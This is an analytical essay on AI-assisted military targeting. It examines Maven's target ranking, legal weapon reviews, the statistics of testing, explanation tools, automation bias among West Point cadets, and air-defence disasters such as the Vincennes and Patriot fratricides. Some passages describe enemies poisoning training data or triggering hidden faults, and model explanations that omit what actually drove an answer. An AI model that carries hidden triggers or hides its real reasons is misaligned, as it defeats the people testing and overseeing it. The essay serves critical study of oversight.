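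Officials cite the number of targets to show that Maven works, but this does not prove that anyone built it to maximise that number. In a total, a mistaken strike, such as the one on a girls' school in Minab, counts the same as a successful one. The White House also gave a partial breakdown, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. This is more informative, but it covers less than two-fifths of the total and does not show whether US forces hit the most important targets first.

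Most of what an outsider would need in order to judge the ranking remains undisclosed:

- the criteria behind "strategic importance", their weights, and who sets them;
- whether the order comes from a written rule, a trained model or a language model;
- whether expected civilian harm lowers a target's place or only triggers a separate check;
- how many candidates the system leaves off the list;
- how often commanders change the order.

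Probasco wrote that the details of an operational system were not appropriate to publish. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, from the same Georgetown University research centre, says that public discussion of such tools has relied on "mostly vague notions" of how militaries might apply them. It makes sense to keep the weights secret from an enemy, who could use them to push a command post down the list by moving families in next door, or to draw fire with decoys that score well. But this is no reason to hide the weights from the officers who use the list, and whether those officers can see them is also not public.

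The order of targets may also depend on which language model the system uses. Anthropic's model Claude supplied Maven's language functions until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered agencies to stop using it. Palantir says its software works with other companies' models. If the language model contributes to the ranking, as the press accounts suggest, replacing it could reorder the targets even if the commander's intent stayed the same.

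### Does a ranking tool select targets?

In June 2026, the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, launched a set of AI agents that search its intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders within seconds. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

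Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems do more than assist and increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They argue that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. Their case study is Israel's reported use of systems such as Lavender and the Gospel since October 2023. Sari cites Dorsey and Bo for reports that armed forces also use AI tools to prioritise targets. The evidence is limited because it comes from reported use rather than inspection of the software.

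Their argument is still strong on prioritisation, because the order of a list can greatly influence a decision without removing any options. Suppose a commander can carry out 300 strikes today and receives a ranked list of 900 lawful targets. Unless the commander has a reason to reorder the list, the first 300 will be hit. The ranking will then have largely determined which targets were selected, even though the commander approved every strike.

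### What a force could show its officers

A force that wants its officers to control the ranking could begin by showing them the weights. The reviewer who received "C, A, B" would then see that civilian harm has a weight of 0.1 and could ask who chose it. This is easy if the program uses a weighted sum. A neural network has no comparable short list of weights to display, so the force would have to accept a simpler model, which may rank targets less well, or an approximation of the network, which may mislead officers. Weights are also hard to interpret without their scales. If staff redefine the harm scale in a way that halves every score, they halve the importance of civilian harm while the displayed weight stays the same. Showing the weights may also let units competing for aircraft learn which scores to inflate.

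The software could also show several rankings side by side, each under a label such as "cautious" or "aggressive". In the invented example, the officer would see that A and C change places and B comes last both times, so the decision is between A and C and depends on how much civilian harm should count. With hundreds of strikes a day, nobody would have time to compare every list in full, but the software could reduce the work by highlighting only the targets whose rank changes a lot. An officer who already wants to attack C could pick the ranking that puts it first, so the force would have to record which ranking the officer used and why.

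The machine could also filter targets without ranking them, removing those that are out of range or on the no-strike list and leaving people to order the rest. This keeps the value judgement with the officers but makes the work much slower. Comparing every pair among 50 candidates takes 1,225 comparisons, and tired people take shortcuts. Readers tend to start at the top of even an unranked list, so the software should shuffle it or sort it by something neutral such as location. The filter also needs monitoring, because it can still remove the best candidate without anyone noticing.

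In deliberate targeting, staff have hours or days, so producing several rankings seems worth the delay, at least for targets whose rank depends on the weight given to civilian harm. Filtering alone suits short lists. Neither method is much use when a launcher will be gone in twenty minutes. For such cases, the commander has to choose the weights beforehand, using examples like A, B and C to see what each choice would mean.

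## Testing a system whose reasoning cannot be inspected

An army that cannot look inside a model can still test it by giving it inputs and recording the outputs. Testers can show a neural network 300 vehicles and count the correct labels. They can add rain, lower the light or throw a camouflage net over a launcher, and note when the label changes. They learn how often the system errs in the conditions they tried and which changes tend to affect its answers, but not why it gives those answers. They can therefore be less sure how it will label a vehicle unlike those in the test.

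### Predictable and understandable

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines two qualities that people want from military AI. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can follow the reasons for what it does. A system can have one quality without the other. Anyone can understand a pressure mine, but nobody can predict whether a soldier or a child will step on it. Users of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow could predict its answers well enough while the pictures stayed the same, but they had no idea what produced those answers.

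Testing a system from outside mainly provides evidence of how predictable it is. The campaign group Article 36 argues in a podcast that without sufficient understanding of a system, people also lose the ability to predict its behavior. This is too strong for familiar conditions, where a long record of correct answers is a fair guide to the next one, but it is right about unfamiliar conditions. For example, someone who knows that the classifier relies on snow can foresee, without testing it, that it may misclassify a husky in winter.

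William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, also warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may reach acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in the field with disastrous results. Commanders usually deal with a weapon's known faults by restricting its use, but Wood and Rebera point out that this fails when users do not know which mistakes are possible. An officer can keep a drone away from schools if tests have shown that it mistakes buses for troop carriers, but will not know to do so if nobody has discovered the fault.

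### What the legal review asks

Testing an opaque system is a legal problem as well as an engineering one, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are bound by the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to carry out such reviews. The United States and Israel, which have not joined the protocol, conduct reviews as a matter of policy.

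Reviewers first ask whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, and then whether a general rule does, such as the ban on weapons that cannot be directed at a military objective. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those findings into a checklist for commanders.

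A learning system makes each part of this harder. Buchan lists four difficulties:

- The developers may be unable to explain a good test record, which may then be "more luck than judgement".
- The training data may be incomplete, synthetic or biased.
- A system that keeps learning may behave in ways that no test covered.
- An enemy may tamper with the system or with what its sensors see.

Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy reviewers on these points. If they can't, reviewers may have to limit the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, or refuse approval if none of these limits is adequate.

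Others are stricter. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that AI with no degree of interpretability is inconsistent with states' obligations under the laws of war. The ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* holds that if opacity prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining an autonomous weapon's output, they lack control over its effects, and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. This conflates explaining an output with limiting its effects. A weapon that relies on an opaque classifier but can fire only at large ships in an empty stretch of sea may produce outputs no one can explain and still be unable to reach a civilian. Near a town, where only the classifier keeps the weapon from striking civilians, the ICRC's conclusion is much harder to dispute.

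Goussac and Liivoja (2026) write in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that companies hold much of the test data and expertise that reviewers need, and that trade secrets, liability worries and classification can keep these from the state. Buchan stresses that a state buying a weapon must review it independently, whatever the seller says about its legality. The state may still have to rely on the seller's data for that review.

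Mistakes at this stage are passed down to people who are badly placed to notice them. In Boothby's view, commanders are entitled to assume that the systems their state issues are lawful within the stated limits. Those limits must therefore be specific enough to apply. A commander can apply "below 20 kilometres an hour on dry roads", but "in suitable conditions" leaves the commander to decide which conditions are suitable, which the reviewer should have settled.

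### Whether the review covers software that recommends

Article 36 does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so states and scholars disagree about whether it covers decision-support systems. Buchan defines a means of warfare as any equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Under this definition, Article 36 would not require review of software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. It would require review of Lavender and the Gospel because they help officers find people and buildings to attack, even though officers make the final decision.

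The American approach is narrower. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", so whether it reviews software depends on whether the software is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan would treat all of Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a weapon system, because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. In the Maven Smart System, a person's decision interrupts that chain, so an American review might not cover the part of Maven that suggests or ranks targets.

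The ICRC wants reviews of AI used in military decisions wherever it affects how forces employ weapons. Goussac and Liivoja reach a similar conclusion from Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the laws of war and ensure respect for them. They argue that a state that fields an AI tool without checking whether it can be used lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. This duty also binds states that are not party to Additional Protocol I, and it continues after the tool enters service. In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), they favour examining what a tool does and whether the law regulates that function over debating how to classify the tool.

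The functional approach is more persuasive because a false match can kill civilians whether it comes from a missile's seeker or a list on an analyst's screen. But the approach needs a limit, because almost any military software affects attacks somehow, and a small legal office that has to review every map and spreadsheet will review none of them well.

Even a broad review covers only part of how a target is chosen. Buchan notes that Article 36 requires an assessment of a weapon's legality, not its technical efficiency. A program that lists only permissible targets could therefore pass review even if it ranks them badly for the commander's purposes.

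### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 independent trials. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a system that errs occasionally can have a clean run. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a 1 percent error rate would therefore pass all 300 trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which is roughly one time in twenty. This is what statisticians mean when they say, at 95 percent confidence, that the system's error rate is below about 1 percent.

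The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so making it ten times tighter takes ten times as many trials. The last column of the table applies each bound to 13,000 strikes, roughly the White House's total for the Iran campaign. It shows how many wrong identifications would still be possible after a test with no errors, not how many occurred.

| Trials without an error | Error rate is below about | Errors this would allow in 13,000 strikes |
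|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,235 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the system fails once, testers need about 473 trials, rather than 300, to support the 1 percent bound. If they fix the fault and repeat the same 300 trials, a clean second run proves much less than a clean first run would have, because the engineers have now fitted the system to the test.

The trials also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Three hundred frames of one lorry driving past a camera count as little more than one trial. If the testers filmed ten lorries thirty times each, the results may count as closer to ten trials than 300, and ten trials without an error support only an upper bound of about 26 percent on the error rate.

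An overall error rate can hide how little testing was done in the conditions that matter. If a system made no errors in 300 trials but only 15 of them were at night, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate at night is about 18 percent. The test must also include examples of what the system should not target, which were missing from the data for the Gospel, an Israeli targeting system.

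Testing each component separately does not establish a limit on the whole system's error rate. Suppose five programs in sequence clean up an image, detect a vehicle, classify it, match it to a file and recommend a strike. If each is right 99 percent of the time, failures are independent and any one failure makes the result wrong, the chain is right about 95 percent of the time. Real failures are often related, which can make the chain more or less reliable than that. The ICRC warns that an error in one decision-support system can cascade through a planning process. Boothby asks whether anybody can explain the output of several linked systems, even if each can be explained alone.

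### When the result stops applying

Like calibration, a bound on the error rate from testing holds only for cases similar to those in the trials. Suppose a system errs 0.2 percent of the time in dry weather and 20 percent of the time in snow. Tests in dry weather will probably show a very low error rate, but if 30 percent of the system's use is in snow, it will err about 6 percent of the time overall.

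The ICRC notes that training data can lose their value quickly once fighting starts, because each side tries to act in ways the other does not expect. Test data can become outdated for the same reason. Boothby wants testers to reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data that the system will receive, and the tasks it will perform. That is the right aim, but Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), observe that simulations that replicate reality remain particularly difficult to build.

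Deception undermines the test results more than a change in the weather does, because the bound assumes that cases arise roughly as they did in the test, and an enemy has every reason to make sure they do not. A fault that appears in one random case in 10,000 may never show up in 3,000 trials, but an enemy who discovers it can produce it on demand, for example by painting the pattern that triggers it on every launcher. Buchan describes the opposite trick, altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. An enemy can also plant a fault through the training data. Goussac and Liivoja warn that a model trained on manipulated data may misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal.

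Testers can respond by having people attack the system, which finds faults that random trials would miss. But a failed attack shows only that those people, with their time and tools, did not succeed. This kind of testing has no simple equivalent of the 3,000-trial bound, because nobody can randomly sample the attacks a future enemy might devise.

After an update, the existing test results describe the old version of the model. Wood and Rebera note that engineers may retrain models within weeks or months, too quickly for a full review before the next version replaces the last. If a full test needs 3,000 trials and a range can run 100 a day, the test takes 30 days. If the supplier updates the model every two weeks, the army never completes a test of the version it is using.

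Lawyers have a rule for deciding when a changed weapon needs another review, but it suits mechanical weapons better than machine-learning models. Under Buchan's test, a material change requires a new review. Converting software that defends a state's own network into software that pursues attackers on their networks is material, but making a drone lighter to save fuel is not. Vestner and Borgesano take a similar distinction, between "significant" and "minor" changes, from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations. Australia instead plans, according to its guide, to extend the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

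When a drone is made lighter, an engineer can usually tell from the drawings what the change will affect. Retraining a neural network may adjust every weight slightly without changing the system's purpose, screen or name. Nobody can tell whether that change is material without testing the new version, so a force has to test it before deciding whether to review it. The force could run a short standard set of trials after every update and order a full review if the results shift. It would have to replace some of the trials regularly, or developers would learn to pass them.

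### Tests without an agreed right answer

Everything so far assumes that testers can recognise an error. They can check whether the system has correctly identified a rocket launcher by inspecting the vehicle, but they check its identification of a "fighter" against a label that a person supplied. The error rate for "fighters" therefore measures how often the system disagrees with the person who labelled the data.

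Suppose three officers label the same 300 files and agree on only 240. Engineers test the system against the first officer's labels, and it matches all 300. By the arithmetic above, it disagrees with that officer less than 1 percent of the time. But on the 60 disputed files, at least one colleague chose a different label. More testing against the first officer's labels will make the figure look more precise without determining who was right. The check on Lavender had this weakness because it measured affiliation with Hamas, and the legal criterion is narrower.

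A ranking of targets may have no error rate. If nobody has decided how much civilian harm should count against military advantage, an order such as "C, A, B" is neither correct nor incorrect. Testers can still check whether the program gives the same order twice and whether it responds to a change in the harm score, but not whether it responds by the right amount.

Goussac and Liivoja describe the legal review as a procedural mechanism that applies existing law but does not create new standards or bring states to a common reading of the old ones. Boothby suggests that states set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses of AI, high for any use of force and perhaps absolute for decisions about nuclear weapons. But a test can show whether a system meets a threshold only if someone has defined what counts as a correct answer. Commanders and lawyers therefore need to agree on the answers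 to sample cases before the engineers run the test, and to record the cases on which they could not agree.

### Explanation tools

Some engineers try to reduce opacity with tools that explain a model's output. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the label. Other tools list the features that raised a person's score, or show the smallest change that would have altered the result. A language model can also generate a written explanation of its output.

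Suppose a model labels a lorry as a launcher and a heat map highlights the tubes on its back. The heat map shows at most that the model relied on that part of the picture, not that it recognised launch tubes. The model may be reacting to long parallel edges, which a load of drainpipes also has.

The map may also be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents what the model used. Testers can check by blanking out the tubes. If the score hardly changes, the tubes mattered little, even if the map highlighted them. The model's written reasons may likewise have played no part in producing its answer. To test them, testers can add a clue to the file, such as a serial number found only on confirmed targets, and see whether the answer changes. If it does and the written reasons never mention the clue, they omit something that influenced the answer.

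Wood, in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, doubts that explanation tools can help much by themselves, because models that explain themselves can be as opaque in practice as models that don't, and explanations help only people who have reason to trust them. Explanations may also give users a false sense of security and make them less likely to suspect that something is wrong. Wood accepts that explanations could help someone who already knows a system well, but says that only thorough research on real teams, with and without the tools, can settle the matter. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) take a contrasting position, as indicated by their title, *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*.

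Such research would have to count the wrong targets that officers approve, because explanations could raise overall accuracy while letting more wrong targets through. In a hypothetical trial, officers review 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. Without explanations, they reject six of the wrong ones and, mistakenly, nine of the 90 right ones. With explanations, they reject four of the wrong ones and two of the right ones. Their overall accuracy rises from 87 to 92 percent, and they probably feel more confident, but they approve six wrong targets instead of four.

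In *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Khyati Singh proposes a "comprehension test" that an operator passes by explaining why the system recommends a target. The operator need not know the code, but must know the system's inputs, logic and shortcomings, such as an inability to tell a combatant with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. Developers can list the inputs, and ordinary testing can reveal that kind of error. But if the system is a neural network, the operator can learn its logic only from a faithful explanation, so explanation tools could help there.

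On present evidence, explanation tools are safest to use on the test range. If a heat map highlights the tubes on a target, testers can check whether the system also identifies drainpipes as targets. A misleading map would waste some of their time, but an officer who believes one minutes before a strike may approve the wrong target.

### Trusting a system as a handler trusts a dog

Wood's own proposal relies on familiarity. Owners often trust their dogs more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood argues that people who work with an opaque system can likewise learn when it is liable to misbehave, and should see themselves as its handlers rather than its users.

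Under the proposal, an army's handlers would join while engineers are still training the system, learn about its data, watch its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions allow its use, halt a strike if conditions do not, and answer for what the system does. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

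Wood concedes that the comparison between dogs and machines has limits. Dogs err out of fear or frenzy, while machines err because of bad data or enemy interference, so the warning signs differ. One faulty program may also run on many weapons at once. Another risk is that soldiers become attached to their machines, and Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

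Rare errors are a more serious difficulty, because a handler's experience, like a test, can miss them. Suppose a system makes one grave error in 1,000 outputs, and a handler sees the true result of 20 outputs a day for 60 days. After 1,200 outputs, the handler still has a 30 percent chance of never having seen the error. A handler who has seen it once or twice may not know what caused it. A dog may give warning by growling or stiffening, but a model can give a wrong answer with the same high score as a right one.

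Gaining this experience also depends on finding out whether the system was right. A dog handler sees at once when the dog has seized the wrong man, but someone who handles a list of suspected fighters may never learn which names were mistakes. That person can become very familiar with a system without getting any better at predicting its errors. Wood's demand that handlers try to break the system is the best answer to both problems, because actively looking for failures will reveal far more of them than waiting for them to occur.

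Frequent updates are a harder problem for the proposal. Unlike a dog's behavior, a model's may change suddenly when it is retrained, and its handler will still expect the old behavior. Involving handlers in the retraining is feasible for a small unit with its own drones, but hardly feasible for Maven, because most of its users could not attend a single training run.

The proposal therefore suits a crew that works with one system for years, checks its results quickly and knows when it changes. A reconnaissance drone whose sightings the crew can confirm by eye is a good candidate. If armies also want to hold handlers responsible for a system's mistakes, as Wood does, handlers need the power to refuse an update until they have worked with the new version. But delaying an update is risky, because the old version may contain a flaw that the enemy has already found.

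## Reviewing a recommendation: what the person at the screen can add

Testing and long familiarity do not reveal every error, so armies also rely on a person to check recommendations before anyone acts on them. Almost every military doctrine that provides for AI promises a "human in the loop", according to Khyati Singh's article in Small Wars Journal. How much this person can add depends on what they can check and whether they are free to reject a recommendation.

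### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a system recommends striking a garage as a drone workshop, with a score of 88 out of 100. If the reviewing officer sees only the address, the score and two buttons, the review is only a formality. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says meaningful judgement would require reviewing the identification, assessing proportionality and deciding whether to strike. To do this, the officer needs the five things in the table.

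| The reviewer needs | In the case of the garage | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | A source the system did not use, such as a new drone video | Reviewers' written reasons only repeat the system's output |
| The criterion applied | What the system counts as a "workshop", and what a score of 88 means | Reviewers disagree about what they have approved |
| The alternatives | Other explanations, other targets and the option of waiting | The records contain approvals and refusals, but no target that a reviewer postponed or exchanged |
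| Time | Enough to open the file and follow up a doubt | Difficult cases take no longer than easy ones |
| Power to refuse without penalty | A refusal stops the strike and does not count against the officer | Officers must justify refusals in writing, but not approvals |

Re-examining the evidence the system used does not provide an independent check on its recommendation. If the system flagged a garage from a satellite image, an officer who studies the same image, with a yellow box around the garage, may catch an obvious mistake but will tend to share the system's subtler ones. Separate evidence, such as a drone video of a mechanic fitting car doors, could show that the system was wrong.

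Alternatives matter both for identifying a target and for deciding whether to engage it. The garage may be an ordinary repair shop that buys small electric motors, and so not a permissible target. Or it may be a real workshop, but less important than another one across the valley with no flats above it. An officer who sees one target at a time cannot discover the second problem, however carefully they study the file.

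A reviewer's power to refuse a target can have little effect if staff can ask another reviewer. Suppose four out of five reviewers would refuse the garage, but staff send refused targets to another reviewer, up to three in all. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. To prevent this, the software could keep each refusal in the file and reopen the case only for new evidence. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that incentives and political pressure are among the factors that undermine oversight that formally meets the human-in-the-loop requirement.

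Singh wants operators to be free to dismiss a recommendation because of the context or a "gut feeling", even when its statistical confidence is high. But engineers cannot learn much from an unexplained refusal, so the operator should try to give a reason later, when the decision about the strike no longer depends on it.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If the system is right 98 times in 100, a diligent officer will approve about 98 of every 100 recommendations. An army could tell diligence from habit by mixing known errors into a training queue that is not connected to any weapon. An officer who rejects 15 of 20 such errors is adding something to the system, unlike one who rejects none. This test works only for errors that someone has already recognised.

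### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers resist a machine's advice when it is wrong. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

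The comparison data came from an earlier run of the same experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022. They found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject are overconfident. Across the full sample, people were also more likely to change their answers when the survey described the adviser as well tested.

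Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. The last five were harder because the picture completely hid one of the three features.

In eight of the nine conditions, participants received advice after giving a first answer and could then keep the answer or change it. In the ninth, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The survey attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Whether the advice was right was random.

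The table gives the results for the easier rounds with advice from the AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following wrong advice, among trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first percentages, 3.9 and 9.0, are lower than the last because they are shares of all the trials, including those in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. The advice was wrong about half the time, so counting only those trials roughly doubles the rates, to 7.8 and 18 percent. The modelled figures differ slightly from these because they also adjust for sex, age, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience of it. The higher figures are the relevant ones for an army that wants to know how often officers will approve a machine's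 mistake.

Even these figures may be too low. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice always matched a wrong first answer, and the study counted people who kept that answer as having resisted the advice. Wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, which is close to chance. If they did about as well in the trials, the cadets gave up roughly 11 percent of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong, and the public roughly 35 percent.

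The figure of about 45 percent for rejecting right advice probably does not measure distrust. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and they concede that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials had right advice, the 229 "rejections" make up nearly nine-tenths of those trials. In most of these cases, the cadet had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

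The difference between cadets and the public is large, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain it, though they say they cannot prove this. They surveyed the cadets three years after the public, and people had gained much more experience with AI in between. The researchers argue that the comparison still holds because recognising an aircraft from a guide does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the task, but people's willingness to defer to a machine may have changed since 2022. The cadets also came from one country and the public from nine, and the model does not adjust for nationality.

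Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. The habit is sensible, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Officers with this habit will be only as sceptical of a system as their army's account of its testing leads them to be, so a label such as "extensively tested" can do harm if the tests were poor.

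A system's good record can also weaken the review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could compare the picture with the guide. They left out the harder rounds because nobody could verify the advice by eye. This makes sense for measuring bias, since following advice that one cannot check is not obviously a mistake. But the encouraging result therefore applies to people who knew the criterion and could see the evidence. An officer reviewing a score for "suspected fighter" may not know the criterion or see the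 evidence, and could not use a guide to wings and tails to decide whether target C should come before target A.

Researchers could measure the influence of a recommendation even when nobody agrees on the right answer. Suppose they give two groups of officers the same 100 disputed files. For each file, one group sees a recommendation to strike and the other a recommendation to hold fire, and each group sees a mix of both. If officers approve 70 percent of the strikes that the system recommends and 30 percent of those it advises against, the recommendation changed the outcome in at least 40 percent of cases. This would show how much the officers' decisions depend on the system, though not which decisions were right.

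### Lessons from air defence

Air defence crews have worked with automated advice since the Cold War, including in combat. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied several disasters in detail.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Officers told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the official inquiry found it was climbing and had stayed inside its air corridor.

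The ship's Aegis combat system had the airliner's correct altitude, but it had automatically changed the plane's track number from 4474 to 4131 without the captain knowing. The old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have found the wrong plane. The officer responsible for air defence could have discovered the mistake by checking the display but did not.

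Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output, and write that Aegis had identified a civilian airliner. But according to Bode and Watts, the Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left this to human judgement. On that account, the crew misread correct data rather than overruling a correct identification, so telling them to trust the machine more would not have helped them find the right track. The defence secretary announced changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

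A nearby frigate, USS Sides, received the same radar data. Its captain did not fire, because he knew how a combat aircraft would behave and the radar track did not match. He was also not in the middle of a gunfight.

The Vincennes's captain also had a strong reason not to hold fire. In May 1987, the captain of an American frigate, USS Stark, watched an Iraqi jet for an hour and decided not to engage it. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot and expected them to act aggressively if they believed they were under threat. People are less likely to use their power to refuse if they all remember a case in which holding fire led to deaths, even when no superior punishes anyone for refusing.

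The Patriot missile system went wrong in a different way. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on it for more than 35 years, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is still deciding has in effect approved the shot.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records the deaths of both crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, but that a failure of the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly was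 one contributing factor. Bode and Watts add that the classification criteria reflected anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to trust the system.

After this, commanders wanted a "second look" before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. Hawley recounts that the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer did not know, or did not remember, that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. The missile flew towards the false target, then homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

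These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The other nine were against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success. It also counted about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, but enemy missiles were so rare that these two errors made up a large share of its engagements. The board recommended giving operators more control.

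Hawley blames the army more than the crews. After the 1991 Gulf War, the army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews because the automatic mode seemed to work so well. He warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. Officially, people kept "positive human control", but no one had clearly defined the phrase, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications but did not lengthen their training much. Hawley doubts that even good training would be enough, because people are poor at staying alert for hours when nothing happens.

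In two later cases, the crews were cut off from other sources of information. In 2014, a Buk launcher in eastern Ukraine, apparently operating without its usual command vehicle and radar, shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. In January 2020, an Iranian Tor crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176. Superiors had warned the crew to expect cruise missiles. According to an Iranian commander, the operator tried to call for authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

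Bode and Watts conclude that human control over such systems has become "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators cannot deliberate because the systems are too fast and complex and demand too much of them. Second, control has come to mean less over time as armed forces have handed one task after another to the machine and treated what was left as normal. They argue that for control to be real, operators must understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak. They must also be able to scrutinise the system's decisions rather than over-trust it, and to abort the attack.

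These cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often crews supervise these systems well. When an operator stops a bad shot, there is no wreckage for researchers to study. The evidence on what the operators lacked is still strong, especially for Patriot, where the British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and an army psychologist all found that crews had learned to trust the system. Better training would have helped, but it could not have given the Tor crew more time.

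### How many targets one person can review

An air defence crew has seconds to review a recommendation because a missile may be on its way. Staff who review a list of buildings usually have little time because the army has more targets than reviewers. The average time per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the length of their shift, divided by the number of targets.

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If ten officers had to review them all in one eight-hour shift, each target would get 96 seconds. The number of targets and officers would set that time, without anyone having decided it was enough.

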